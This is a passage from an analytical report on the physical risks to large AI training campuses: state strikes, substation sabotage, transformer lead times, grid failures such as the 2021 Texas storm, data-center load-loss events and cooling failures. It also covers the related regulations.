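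The strikes of 2026 are weak evidence of whether a government would take this risk over AI. Iran attacked data centers in countries without nuclear weapons, during a war that had already begun. Ukraine hit sites that housed AI supercomputers in Russia, a nuclear-armed state, but Russia had been waging a full-scale war against it for more than four years, and Ukraine said its aims were military disruption and retaliation. A peacetime attack by China or the United States on the other's AI campuses would be a far larger step.

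The strikes also did not end a major AI project. Yandex says its supercomputers survived, and nobody has shown that the damage stopped the company from developing new models.

### The case for hardening instead

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War stable. Neither superpower could expect to strike first without facing retaliation, because the other's weapons would survive. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to carry out a successful first strike. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and keep up in AI. He also recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure.

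Mazarr's case rests partly on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no country would suddenly gain absolute power. If he is right, rivals would have less reason to attack, and protecting campuses would be less provocative. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about a rapid recursion, hardened campuses could protect the very project that other states fear most.

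In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the development of advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Owners of threatened data centers have so far responded by protecting them, as with the redesign of Stargate UAE and Yandex's plan to distribute its computing. Neither case directly tests MAIM, because Iran and Ukraine were not demanding an end to the development of superintelligence. But both suggest that threats may lead owners to make data centers harder to disable, which would weaken the threats over time.

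## Sabotage of substations and power lines

Saboteurs without government backing can also cut off a data center's power. Between 2013 and 2026, attackers shot at substations in California and North Carolina and set fire to power cables in Berlin. In each case they damaged a utility's equipment, not the buildings that used the power. Training campuses are vulnerable to the same kind of attack because the substation or line that feeds a campus may be miles outside its fence and belong to someone else.

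### Metcalf, California, 2013

On April 16, 2013, gunfire damaged much of Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) Metcalf substation near San Jose. No customers lost power and nobody was hurt, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013).

The California Public Utilities Commission (2013) found that gunfire had damaged 10 of the 11 transformers in the 500,000-volt part of the substation, and that PG&E switched off all 11 to prevent further harm. Three of the four groups of transformers in the 230,000-volt part were also damaged. The press usually counts 17 damaged transformers in total, which is consistent with these findings if seven were in those three groups. The California Public Utilities Commission (2014) put the property damage at more than $15 million.

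VOA (2014) reported that customers kept their power because grid operators rerouted electricity during the 27 days of repairs. A campus that received all its power through one such substation would have had no other route. If the campus had cost as much as Abilene, 27 idle days would have cost about $460 million, or 30 times the property damage.

Jon Wellinghoff, then chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), believed the attackers were well trained. He feared they were rehearsing for a larger assault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* (2014). Power Magazine reports that the FBI disagreed that the attack was a terrorist rehearsal. The case was still unsolved in 2014, and no arrest is publicly known.

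### Moore County, North Carolina, 2022

On the evening of December 3, 2022, gunfire damaged two Duke Energy substations in Moore County. More than 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety (2022).

Duke restored power to about 10,000 customers by Monday night but had to replace heavy equipment to reconnect most of the others (WHQR, *Repairs complete on Moore County substations, power returning*, 2022). It finished the repairs on Wednesday morning. Almost all households had power by 5 p.m. that day (Schoenbaum, *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting*, 2022), so the outage lasted about four days. *Duke Restores Power, Hardens Grid After Substation Attack* (ENR, 2022) dates the start of restoration to December 8, but other outlets were already reporting it on December 7.

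PBS's *Duke Energy repairs all equipment damaged in North Carolina weekend shooting* (2022) quotes Duke's statement that it had repaired or replaced all the damaged equipment. Duke must have had suitable replacements in stock or found them nearby, because a newly ordered transformer would have taken far longer than four days to arrive.

A campus would need much larger equipment. If each of the 45,000 customers used 2 kilowatts on average, they needed about 90 MW in total, slightly less than the computing equipment in one Abilene building uses.

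The state, Duke and the county offered rewards of up to $75,000 in total. Two years later, investigators had still not announced an arrest.

### Berlin, January 2026

Early on January 3, 2026, arsonists set fire to power cables on a bridge over a canal in the Lichterfelde district of Berlin. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, about 45,000 households with 100,000 people and more than 2,200 businesses, including 74 care homes, lost power in freezing weather. It was the city's longest outage since 1945.

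Several high-voltage cables crossed the canal on the same bridge, and the fire destroyed them together, a common-cause failure. The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, reconnected about 7,000 households during the first night by using other parts of its network, according to its *after the fire* (2026). Households without another route had to wait for a temporary repair. DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) reported that about 24,700 households were still without power on January 6.

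All customers had power again on January 7, within 100 hours of the fire, but Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the company's target for returning the grid to its original state. A customer can therefore have full power for months while the network supplying it has less backup than before.

Emergency generators helped hospitals and care homes but would hardly help a campus. According to the German government's answer to lawmakers in the Bundestag's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), the federal relief agency THW used 22 generators in the area. THW has several hundred nationwide, with capacities of up to 200 kilovolt-amperes (at most 0.2 MW) each. One Abilene building would need at least 500 of the largest ones for its computing equipment alone.

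### Who claimed the Berlin attack, and why

A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed responsibility in a letter that German authorities judged authentic. In it, the group complained about the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. But AI was only one of its grievances. The group's stated target was the fossil fuel economy, and most of the people it harmed had nothing to do with data centers.

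Investigators have made limited progress. In February 2026, the government said that federal prosecutors suspected members of a Vulkangruppe but were also considering other perpetrators. Another group with the same name had condemned the attack. Police offered €1 million for information and received several hundred tips, but *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (Koch-Klaucke, 2026) reported in mid-July that police had announced no breakthrough. Four days later, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) cited a *Welt am Sonntag* report that federal police had identified suspects. Their names and the evidence against them had not become public.

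Four other people are under investigation for an earlier arson in Berlin, in September 2025, which cut power to about 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses. The attackers said they were targeting the technology park in Adlershof and its companies and research institutes, including those in IT and robotics, according to the news agency report *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026). Mandurino gives a damage estimate of up to €70 million.

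A March 2024 attack on the power supply of Tesla's factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, is a closer comparison for a training campus. A group also using the Vulkangruppe name damaged a high-voltage pylon to cut off the factory's electricity. Tesla put its losses at several hundred million euros, although the attackers had not touched the factory. Other companies, a clinic and private homes also lost power.

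Attacks in Germany continued in 2026. In September, police arrested a 48-year-old man suspected of sabotaging power lines near coal plants in three states, according to Berliner Abendblatt's *Sabotage am Stromnetz*. On October 5, arsonists damaged cables in the Berlin district of Marzahn, and Stromnetz Berlin had to disconnect 19 businesses. Berliner Morgenpost's *Starkstromkabel in Marzahn in Brand gesetzt* reports that a different group claimed the attack, saying it targeted technology companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. The businesses had generator power by about 9 a.m., so the disruption lasted only hours.

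### Why large power transformers are slow to replace

The three attacks caused outages of four days at most, partly because utilities could reroute power, repair damaged equipment or find replacements. The outcome would be much worse if a campus lost large power transformers that were beyond repair.

Manufacturers build each of these transformers to order. The buyer specifies the voltages on both sides, the amount of power it must handle and the electrical characteristics that let it share load with neighboring transformers. A transformer built for one substation may therefore not work at another, even if it handles the same amount of power. Once the specifications are set, the factory winds the copper coils, stacks a core of special steel, dries the insulation and tests the finished transformer at high voltage.

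Few factories can make the largest transformers, and few mills produce the special steel used in them. The United States has imported about four-fifths of its large power transformers, so its utilities compete with buyers around the world. Data centers are adding to the demand.

Delivering a large transformer is also slow. It can weigh several hundred tons, too much for many bridges and ordinary rail cars, so the carrier has to plan a route, get permits and often hire one of the few special rail cars. Technicians then have to install the parts that were shipped separately, fill the transformer with oil and test it again.

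The International Energy Agency found in *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) that buyers were waiting up to four years for large power transformers, and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. In an emergency, a utility may be able to get a transformer sooner by buying another customer's unit or borrowing a spare. But because chips lose value quickly, a campus that waited the full four years for power would have written off 80 percent of its cost, on the five-year basis used earlier.

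### A campus with four transformers

A hypothetical campus has four identical transformers, any three of which can supply full power. If it cost as much as Abilene, each day it sat completely idle would cost about $17 million.

If one transformer fails, the other three keep the campus running at full power. The immediate loss is only the price of repair or replacement, but the campus no longer has a spare.

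If a second one fails, the remaining two can supply only two-thirds of full power. Idling a third of the chips costs about $5.7 million a day. The total depends almost entirely on how long the campus has to wait:

| Time to restore a third transformer | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|
| 27 days, as for repairs at Metcalf | about $150 million |
| 3 months | about $510 million |
| 2 years | about $4.2 billion |
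| 4 years | about $8.3 billion |

The operator could reduce these losses by running every chip at lower power instead of switching off a third of them, because moderately limiting a chip's power usually reduces its speed by a smaller proportion. Transformers can also run above their normal rating for a while, particularly in cold weather, but this shortens their lives.

A longer wait for a replacement also raises the chance of losing a second transformer. Suppose each transformer has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. After the first failure, the chance that at least one of the remaining three fails is about 0.2 percent over 27 days, 6 percent over two years and 11 percent over four. An owner who orders a replacement only after the first failure therefore takes a considerable risk.

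A fifth transformer kept in storage would pay for itself if it prevented two days at two-thirds power, assuming it cost $10 million.

However, an attack like the one at Metcalf could damage all four transformers at once, and the fifth too if the owner stored it in the same yard.

### What CIP-014 requires

The Metcalf attack led to mandatory physical security rules for the North American grid. In March 2014, FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, to draft a standard within 90 days. FERC approved the result, CIP-014, that November.

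The standard applies to companies that own transmission equipment. An owner must first study which of its substations could, if disabled, destabilize the grid, split it uncontrollably or cause a cascading blackout. An independent organization checks the study. For each such substation, the owner then assesses the threats and weaknesses and writes a security plan with a timetable, which another outside reviewer examines. Owners with at least one such substation must repeat the study every 30 months, and other owners every 60 months.

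CIP-014 does not prescribe walls, cameras or any other particular measure. The owner decides what protection suits the site.

The standard requires studies only of larger substations. It covers all those operating at 500,000 volts or more. A substation operating at 200,000 to 499,000 volts is covered if it connects to at least three other substations and its lines total more than 3,000 points. Each line below 300,000 volts counts for 700 points, and each line at or above 300,000 counts for 1,300. The standard also covers some substations for other reasons, such as their importance to a nuclear plant.

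A substation that serves mainly one campus usually would not qualify for protection under these rules. With two 345,000-volt lines, it would have 2,600 points and too few connections. A third line to a third substation would bring it to 3,900 points, and the owner would have to include it in the study. But the owner would need a security plan only if losing the substation could destabilize the wider grid. Normally, the loss would shut down the campus and leave more electricity for other customers.

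A campus could be an exception if it takes its power from a major substation that the grid also needs, or if it is so large that its sudden disconnection could destabilize the grid. But an AI company that owns its substation is usually just a customer under these rules, so CIP-014 would not require it to protect the equipment.

The standard also does not account for the value of what a customer does with its power, so $31 billion of idle chips counts as a private loss. That is reasonable for a rule meant to prevent regional blackouts, but campus owners have to arrange protection themselves and may also have to pay the utility for it.

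The Moore County attack showed that there is a similar gap for the public, because 45,000 customers can lose power for days without any danger to the wider grid. FERC asked NERC to review the standard after the attack. In 2023, NERC recommended making the risk studies clearer and more consistent, but it did not recommend covering more types of substations.

### Threats against data centers in the United States

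Physical attacks on US data centers are rare. No attack is publicly known to have shut down a large AI campus in 2025 or 2026, directly or through its power supply.

Threats and confrontations are more common. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Arrests are a poor measure of violence, however. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* mentions one person who was arrested for speaking a few seconds too long.

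The same article describes leaked security reports obtained by *Wired*. One, from a New York intelligence office, warned that AI could fuel large protests that turn into unrest and extremist violence over the next five years. Another, from an intelligence-sharing center in western Pennsylvania, said that foreign states, criminals and extremists "may target U.S. data centers." The documents also purportedly show the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security looking into "anti-tech extremism."

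These warnings describe what might happen and are not evidence of a particular plot. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told *Wired* that agencies have a long tradition of treating protest and strong opinions as signs of coming violence. He also called reports of suspicious activity "incredibly unreliable." Counting every angry meeting as a security threat would exaggerate the danger and could make peaceful opposition harder.

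In 2021, a Texas man pleaded guilty to planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. The FBI had arrested him before he could carry out the attack.

The lack of successful attacks is only modestly reassuring because there are so few giant campuses. If 20 campuses each had a 5 percent chance of being attacked every year, there would still be about a 13 percent chance (0.95⁴⁰) that none would be attacked in two years. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is too little evidence to distinguish an annual risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. The German attacks suggest that the risk could rise quickly if a small group decided to target technology companies.

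### Barriers, alarms, second feeds and spares

Walls around a substation can stop bullets and hide equipment from people outside. Fire walls between transformers can keep a fire from spreading from one to the next. But transformers need air for cooling, and power lines have to enter, so a substation is hard to enclose completely. An ordinary wall also does little against drones like those that knocked out two substations in Vladimir.

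Cameras and other sensors can alert guards or police, discourage some attackers and help investigators afterward, but they cannot stop an attack before help arrives. At Metcalf, PG&E's security staff received an intrusion alarm, yet the attackers still damaged most of the large transformers. The same can happen at an unstaffed substation far from a police station. On-site guards can respond faster, but stationing them at every substation is expensive.

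Protecting the most important points may also lead attackers to choose others. After the September 2025 arson, Stromnetz Berlin increased security at substations and other critical points, according to an answer published by Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus. In January, the arsonists attacked a cable bridge instead. A utility cannot guard hundreds of miles of lines as well as it can guard a few substations.

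A second power feed can keep a campus running when guards and walls fail to protect the first. It needs to come from a different substation and share no bridge, trench or row of pylons with the first. It also needs enough capacity, because if each line can carry only half of the campus's power, losing one leaves the campus at half power.

Two power feeds that follow separate routes may still start at the same upstream substation or power plant. A campus owner therefore has to ask the utility where both feeds begin and how the network would supply them after a major failure. On-site gas plants can be another source of power if they can run without the grid.

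Spare transformers shorten an outage once protection has failed. Under a program run by the Edison Electric Institute, an industry association, participating US utilities must sell spares to one another, but only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. A local shooting might not trigger that obligation. Other arrangements let utilities share spares voluntarily or pay for access to a common stock.

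Sharing spare transformers costs less than buying one for every site, but it works only if the spare fits and nobody else needs it at the same time. A coordinated attack could leave several sites needing the same spare. A campus owner that is not a utility may also have no right to a shared spare unless its utility can obtain one for it.

AI companies could share spare transformers more easily if they used the same design at several campuses. Two or three spares stored in different places could then protect all the campuses against ordinary failures and smaller attacks. The companies would still need to arrange cranes, trained crews and a road or railway strong enough to carry the transformers in advance.

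## The Texas grid failure of February 2021 and today's large loads

Cold weather can cut off far more customers at once than the sabotage in Moore County and Berlin did. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants and gas wells across Texas, and the state's grid operator disconnected customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages, according to FERC and NERC's joint report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The report cites an estimate that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion.

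The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state. That grid has only weak links to its neighbors and can import little more than 1,000 MW. MISO, a grid operator that covers parts of the South that were also freezing, imported nearly 13,000 MW on February 15 from milder regions farther east.

### Frozen power plants

In Texas and neighboring parts of the south-central United States, 1,045 generating units broke down, lost part of their output or could not start between February 8 and 20. Many had trouble more than once, so the investigators counted 4,124 separate failures. Gas plants made up 58 percent of the affected units, wind farms 27 percent and coal plants 6 percent.

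Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the failures, and fuel problems caused 31 percent. Another 21 percent were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell.

Failures of small parts caused much of the lost generation. Power plants measure pressure with sensing lines, thin tubes filled with water. If the water freezes, the instruments give false readings and the control system may shut down the unit. At one 899 MW gas unit in MISO's territory, six inches of tubing without insulation or heating led to the loss of 238 MW and later of the whole unit. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments and wind turbine blades from ice could have cut ERCOT's freeze-related losses by 67 percent.

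After a similar storm in 2011, FERC and NERC had recommended that owners prepare their generating units for winter, but 26 units in ERCOT still had no winter plan. Across the region, 81 percent of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures within the units' stated design limits. A design temperature in a contract is therefore weak evidence that a campus's gas plant will run in a cold snap.

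### How gas and electricity failed together

Gas wells also bring up water, which can freeze and block them. Some producers shut wells in advance to protect them, and icy roads stopped trucks from removing the water that collected at others. On the worst day, Texas gas production was 70 percent below its January average, when households needed more gas for heating.

Gas wells and processing plants need electricity. Utilities normally spare critical customers such as hospitals during load shedding, but most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers. When ERCOT ordered power cuts, some of these facilities lost power and produced less gas, which left gas-fired power plants with less fuel.

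This loop made the crisis worse but did not start it. Sixty percent of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems had them before the first customer was disconnected. Power losses explain a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production, but that figure includes both deliberate disconnections and lines brought down by ice, which the investigators could not separate. Putting gas facilities on the protected lists would have helped, but it would not have prevented most of the fall in production.

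Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2026) also conclude that no single problem explains the grid failure. They call the failure to identify and address fuel supply chain risks a major contributor, and argue that most proposed remedies do not deal with what actually happened.

### How close the grid came to collapse

The generators on the Texas grid all turn in step, producing current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When the frequency stays too low, power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage.

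Demand in ERCOT reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on February 14. Plants then began failing faster than ERCOT could respond. Shortly after midnight, it called on customers that it pays to cut their demand in an emergency. When that was not enough, it ordered load shedding:

| Time on February 15 | Total load shedding ordered | Grid frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
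| 1:45 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 2:02 a.m. | 10,500 MW | just above 60 Hz |

At 1:51 a.m. the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on the protective equipment at many power plants. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was then running, would have disconnected, and the entire ERCOT grid might have lost power. The frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. A total blackout could have lasted much longer than the actual outages, because most power plants need outside electricity to start.

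Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and continued until just before midnight on February 17. ERCOT planned to rotate the cuts so that each neighborhood lost power only briefly. However, utilities had to leave critical customers connected and keep at least a quarter of total demand in reserve for automatic disconnection. The cuts were so large that utilities had too few other circuits to rotate them among, and some customers went without power for days.

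A training campus could be off for just as long, and three idle days at Abilene would cost about $51 million by the estimate used earlier.

### Why a gas plant is not an independent backup

On-site generation protects a campus well against a fallen power line or a broken transformer. It is much less reliable in a cold snap, which can shut down the grid and freeze the campus's own plant or gas supply at the same time, another common-cause failure.

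A gas contract only partly reduces the risk. Many power plants buy gas or pipeline space on terms that let the supplier cut them off when supplies are short. A firm contract gives the buyer a stronger claim. In 2021, only 29 percent of the gas units that failed for lack of fuel had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. This suggests that firm contracts help, but measuring how much would require the same figure for the units that kept running. Many pipeline operators said they met all their firm commitments, but pipeline space is of little use to a plant if the wells that supply its gas have frozen.

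A campus that relies on one gas pipeline has an additional single point of failure, an issue that also arises at Meta's Hyperion campus. But two pipelines may both draw on the same frozen gas field.

Stored fuel would make the plant more independent, if its turbines can burn diesel as well as gas. At the rate used earlier for a buried hall, a campus drawing 1,000 MW would burn about 6.2 million liters of diesel a day, or about 200 tanker trucks' worth. Three days' supply would cost about $19 million at an assumed price of $1 a liter, not including the tanks. If the fuel prevented one three-day shutdown every 20 years, it would save about $2.5 million a year on average. That might not cover the cost of the tanks and the money tied up in the fuel, so a company that uses the campus only for training could reasonably decide to accept the outage.

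The calculation changes if the campus serves customers, or if a longer failure could damage equipment.

### Data centers in the 2021 storm

Most Texas data centers kept running on diesel generators. Every operator interviewed for the trade magazine DCD's article *How data centers survived the Texas storm* (2021) had at least 48 hours of fuel on site. Digital Realty, one of the largest operators, lost grid power for 10 to 14 hours at a time at some Houston sites and 6 to 12 hours at some Dallas sites.

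However, DCD reports that the health care company Availity lost its data center for 11 hours and that the city of Austin's data center also went down.

The diesel supply also depended on the grid. Suppliers without power could not pump fuel into their trucks, so Digital Realty had to bring it in from other states. Some highways were closed, and on one icy stretch the trucks slowed to about five miles an hour. The fuel barely arrived within the promised 24 hours.

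These data centers were far smaller than a training campus. One building in Houston had 65,000 gallons (about 246,000 liters) of diesel, enough for 7 to 10 days. A 1,000 MW campus would burn that much in about an hour.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin is a more useful model for training. It runs a supercomputer and has no diesel generators. The local utility never cut its power, but the center voluntarily shut down most of its computing from Monday to Friday to leave more electricity for households. This cut its demand from about 6 MW to less than 1 MW. It kept one pump running to keep the water in its cooling pipes from freezing. Pipes burst in another university building across the street.

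A liquid-cooled campus could do the same on a larger scale by saving a checkpoint, stopping the chips and using a small backup power supply to keep water moving and equipment warm. This would require far less fuel than running the chips and could prevent a three-day interruption from becoming months of repairs.

### Samsung's chip factory in Austin

Samsung's Austin factory, a large high-technology customer, had to stop production. KED Global's *Natural disasters further tighten global chip supply* (2021) dates the shutdown to 4 p.m. on February 16. Kim's *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (2021) reports that Texas had ordered the area's chipmakers to halt production. NXP and Infineon also had to stop work at their plants.

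ERCOT ended its load shedding about 32 hours after the factory closed, but Samsung took until March 31, 43 days after the shutdown, to restore production to 90 percent of normal. Samsung said the interruption affected about 71,000 wafers, the silicon disks on which it makes chips, and cost 300 billion to 400 billion won. DCD's *Samsung Foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m, Pyeongtaek fab expansion coming soon* converts this to $270 million to $360 million, about the cost of 16 to 21 idle days at Abilene.

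The authorities announced the power and water cuts in advance, which gave Samsung some time to prepare. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* reported that, according to a company executive, this helped Samsung recover sooner than expected. Without notice, the losses would probably have been higher.

A training campus should restart much faster than a chip factory. Making a chip takes weeks and hundreds of delicate steps, and an interruption can ruin unfinished wafers and throw machines out of adjustment. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint once power and cooling are back, provided nothing froze. But a campus could be ordered to shut down just as the factories were. Texas shut them during a worldwide chip shortage, so a campus owner has little reason to expect an exemption because its equipment is valuable.

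### Weatherization and the storm of January 2026

Texas responded in June 2021 with SB 3, a law that requires power companies to prepare their plants for extreme weather and submit to inspections. Gas facilities that supply power plants face similar requirements, and the state can now designate them as critical customers, but only if they are prepared to operate in a weather emergency. The detailed rule for power plants, issued that October, called for measures such as wind breaks, insulation and monthly winter tests of freeze protection.

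SB 3 imposes these duties on utilities and companies that generate electricity for others. It might not cover a plant that serves only its owner's campus, in which case the owner would have to set its own standard.

*Weatherization Overview* (Kezell, 2026), a presentation for ERCOT, credits the rules with making the grid more reliable over five winters. A boom in solar farms and battery storage since 2021 has also helped, according to The Texas Tribune.

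The Texas grid came through Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 without a repeat of 2021, although cooling failed at Abilene that month. ERCOT did not declare an energy emergency or ask the public to save power, and there were no systemwide outages, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). An ERCOT presentation hosted by Texas RE (2026) mentions one local transmission emergency, which operators resolved without rotating outages. ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026) ranks Fern third in severity among six winter storms, but with the lowest share of generating capacity forced out of service.

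ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) describes a thin supply margin on the morning of January 28. The grid's batteries had fallen from about 88 percent charged to 21 percent during the previous evening's peak. Overnight, low wind, high demand and expensive gas kept electricity prices high, so the batteries recharged to only about 44 percent by 5 a.m. Operators had to order more power plants to start. Batteries can cover a short peak, but a cold spell lasting several days can leave too little cheap electricity to recharge them.

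FERC and NERC's joint review of Fern and a second storm, Gianna, found that power plants did better than in most earlier winters. But Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge". Fern also does not show how Texas would cope with the worst cold it has experienced. After the 2021 failure, FERC and NERC noted that Dallas and Houston had been even colder on several days in 1983 than in 2021.

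### SB 6 and who loses power first

Data centers are adding demand to the Texas grid. By January 2026, ERCOT had cleared large customers to draw up to 8,787 MW, though less than half of that was in use, according to its *Monthly Operational Overview January 2026* (2026).

In 2025, Texas passed SB 6, a law that makes it easier to disconnect large electricity customers in an emergency. It applies to sites with demand of 75 MW or more, so a single Abilene-sized building would qualify. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows their power to be cut during load shedding. ERCOT can also have large customers switch to backup generators or reduce demand before it cuts off the public.

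This protects households, but it strengthens the grid less than it may seem. If all 8,787 MW were in use during a failure like that of 2021, disconnecting it would shed the equivalent of 44 percent of the load cut at the peak, but this would only remove demand the new customers had added. Much of this capacity also connected before 2026, so the law's equipment requirement doesn't cover it.

Some cryptocurrency miners and data centers voluntarily cut their power use during Winter Storm Fern, according to ERCOT's chairman, cited in Insurance Journal's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). Miners can stop work at any moment, and doing so saves them money when electricity is expensive.

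Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026) reported that during the 2026 snowstorm the federal government authorized ERCOT and two other power organizations to tell data centers to run their backup generators. A training campus built without generators could help the grid only by stopping its chips.

With a few minutes' warning before a shutdown, a training campus would lose little except time. At Abilene, that time would cost about $12,000 a minute, so the owner has a reason to wait for an order or a payment rather than shut down voluntarily. A campus with its own gas plant could keep running after ERCOT disconnected it if the plant could operate without the grid and still had gas.

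### Northern Virginia, July 10, 2024

Suddenly losing a large amount of demand can also cause trouble for the grid. Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, and on July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of their demand dropped off the grid without warning. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs what happened.

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic switches disconnected the line, then tried three times from each end to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. Because it had not, there were six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each one, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

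The utility's equipment worked as designed and did not disconnect any of the data centers. Their own controls did, by moving the computers to backup power. How quickly a data center returned to the grid depended on the kind of backup it had:

- A battery UPS took over during each fault and handed the computers back once the voltage recovered.
- A rotary UPS used a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine started. Staff usually have to switch it back to the grid by hand.
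- Some data centers had an additional control that counted disturbances. If it detected three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone manually reconnected it.

The counters had the largest effect. The third voltage drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected then and stayed off the grid for hours. Each setting made sense by itself. Utilities retry a line because many faults clear within moments, and data-center owners see repeated faults as a warning of a longer outage. If the utility's switches had waited more than a minute before the second retry, the counters would not have reached three at that point.

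Losing demand has the opposite effect from losing power plants. In Virginia, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to bring it down. Neither rise threatened the grid that evening. A much larger loss of demand could push frequency and voltage high enough to damage equipment or make power plants disconnect, which could turn a surplus into a shortage.

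### Why ride-through matters for a training campus

To ride through faults like these, a data center's equipment has to tolerate the low voltage or draw on stored energy, then return to grid power smoothly.

This would help both the grid and the training campus. A cloud data center with a working UPS can disconnect from the grid without its customers noticing. Training halls often have no UPS for their chips, and ordinary server power supplies can bridge only about 10 to 20 milliseconds, less than the shortest fault in Virginia. Unless something else in the racks stores energy, the chips may shut down, and the run would then have to restart from a checkpoint. A 20-minute stop costs about $240,000 at Abilene, so a campus that had many of them could justify spending a fair amount on ride-through.

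A single campus can now draw enough power to disturb the grid if it suddenly disconnects. With cooling, the full Abilene campus would need roughly 1,000 MW, two-thirds of the demand that Virginia data centers together dropped in 2024. Many of its buildings would probably have similar equipment and settings, so they could all disconnect at once. The Texas grid is also smaller and more isolated than the one that serves Virginia, so the same loss of demand would raise its frequency more.

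Large loads can also disturb the grid when they reconnect. At 1:18 a.m. on the night of the 2021 failure, the loss of one power plant producing 133 MW lowered the frequency by 0.031 Hz. An Abilene building and its cooling need about that much power, so switching them back on without warning would have had a similar effect. NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

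### Larger disconnections and new rules

The same area of Virginia had another loss of about 1,500 MW on February 17, 2025, according to PJM, which operates the grid there. PJM put the July 22, 2026 event at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has experienced, while Texas RE put it at roughly 3,000 MW.

A line failure caused data centers drawing 2,970 MW to disconnect. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which led the controls at other data centers to disconnect a further 1,099 MW. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "too sensitive" and had disconnected too early. He noted that settings at wind and solar farms had once caused a similar problem.

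NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, and it is now a permanent working group. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), NERC published its review of the Virginia event in 2025, held two workshops that year and issued a report on the risks of new kinds of demand. By January 2026 it had also published its *Incident Review* (2026) on cryptocurrency mines, which can drop off the grid in the same way.

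None of this was binding on data centers. NERC's mandatory standards cover utilities and power plants, but not the companies that run large computing sites. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for those companies and submit the first set by December 31. PJM says the first set will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027.

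Utilities and grid operators can impose requirements sooner as a condition of connecting a new site. David Souder, an executive director at PJM, said the rules need to be in place before the demand arrives. Owners of campuses under construction in 2026 are choosing their power equipment before the national ride-through standard exists, so some may later have to change settings or add energy storage to meet it.

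## Cooling failures in Abilene in 2026 and London in 2022

A campus has to shut down if it cannot remove its heat, even if it has all the electricity it needs. Cold weather led to such a shutdown at Stargate Abilene early in 2026, and Google and Oracle had cooling failures at their London data centers during record heat in July 2022. The London sites were cloud facilities, not training campuses.

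### Several days offline in Abilene

The Abilene outage became public through a short passage in Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), an article about an abandoned lease. Insurance Journal (2026) republished the full article. People familiar with the incident told Bloomberg that winter weather had affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery and that buildings had gone offline "for days."

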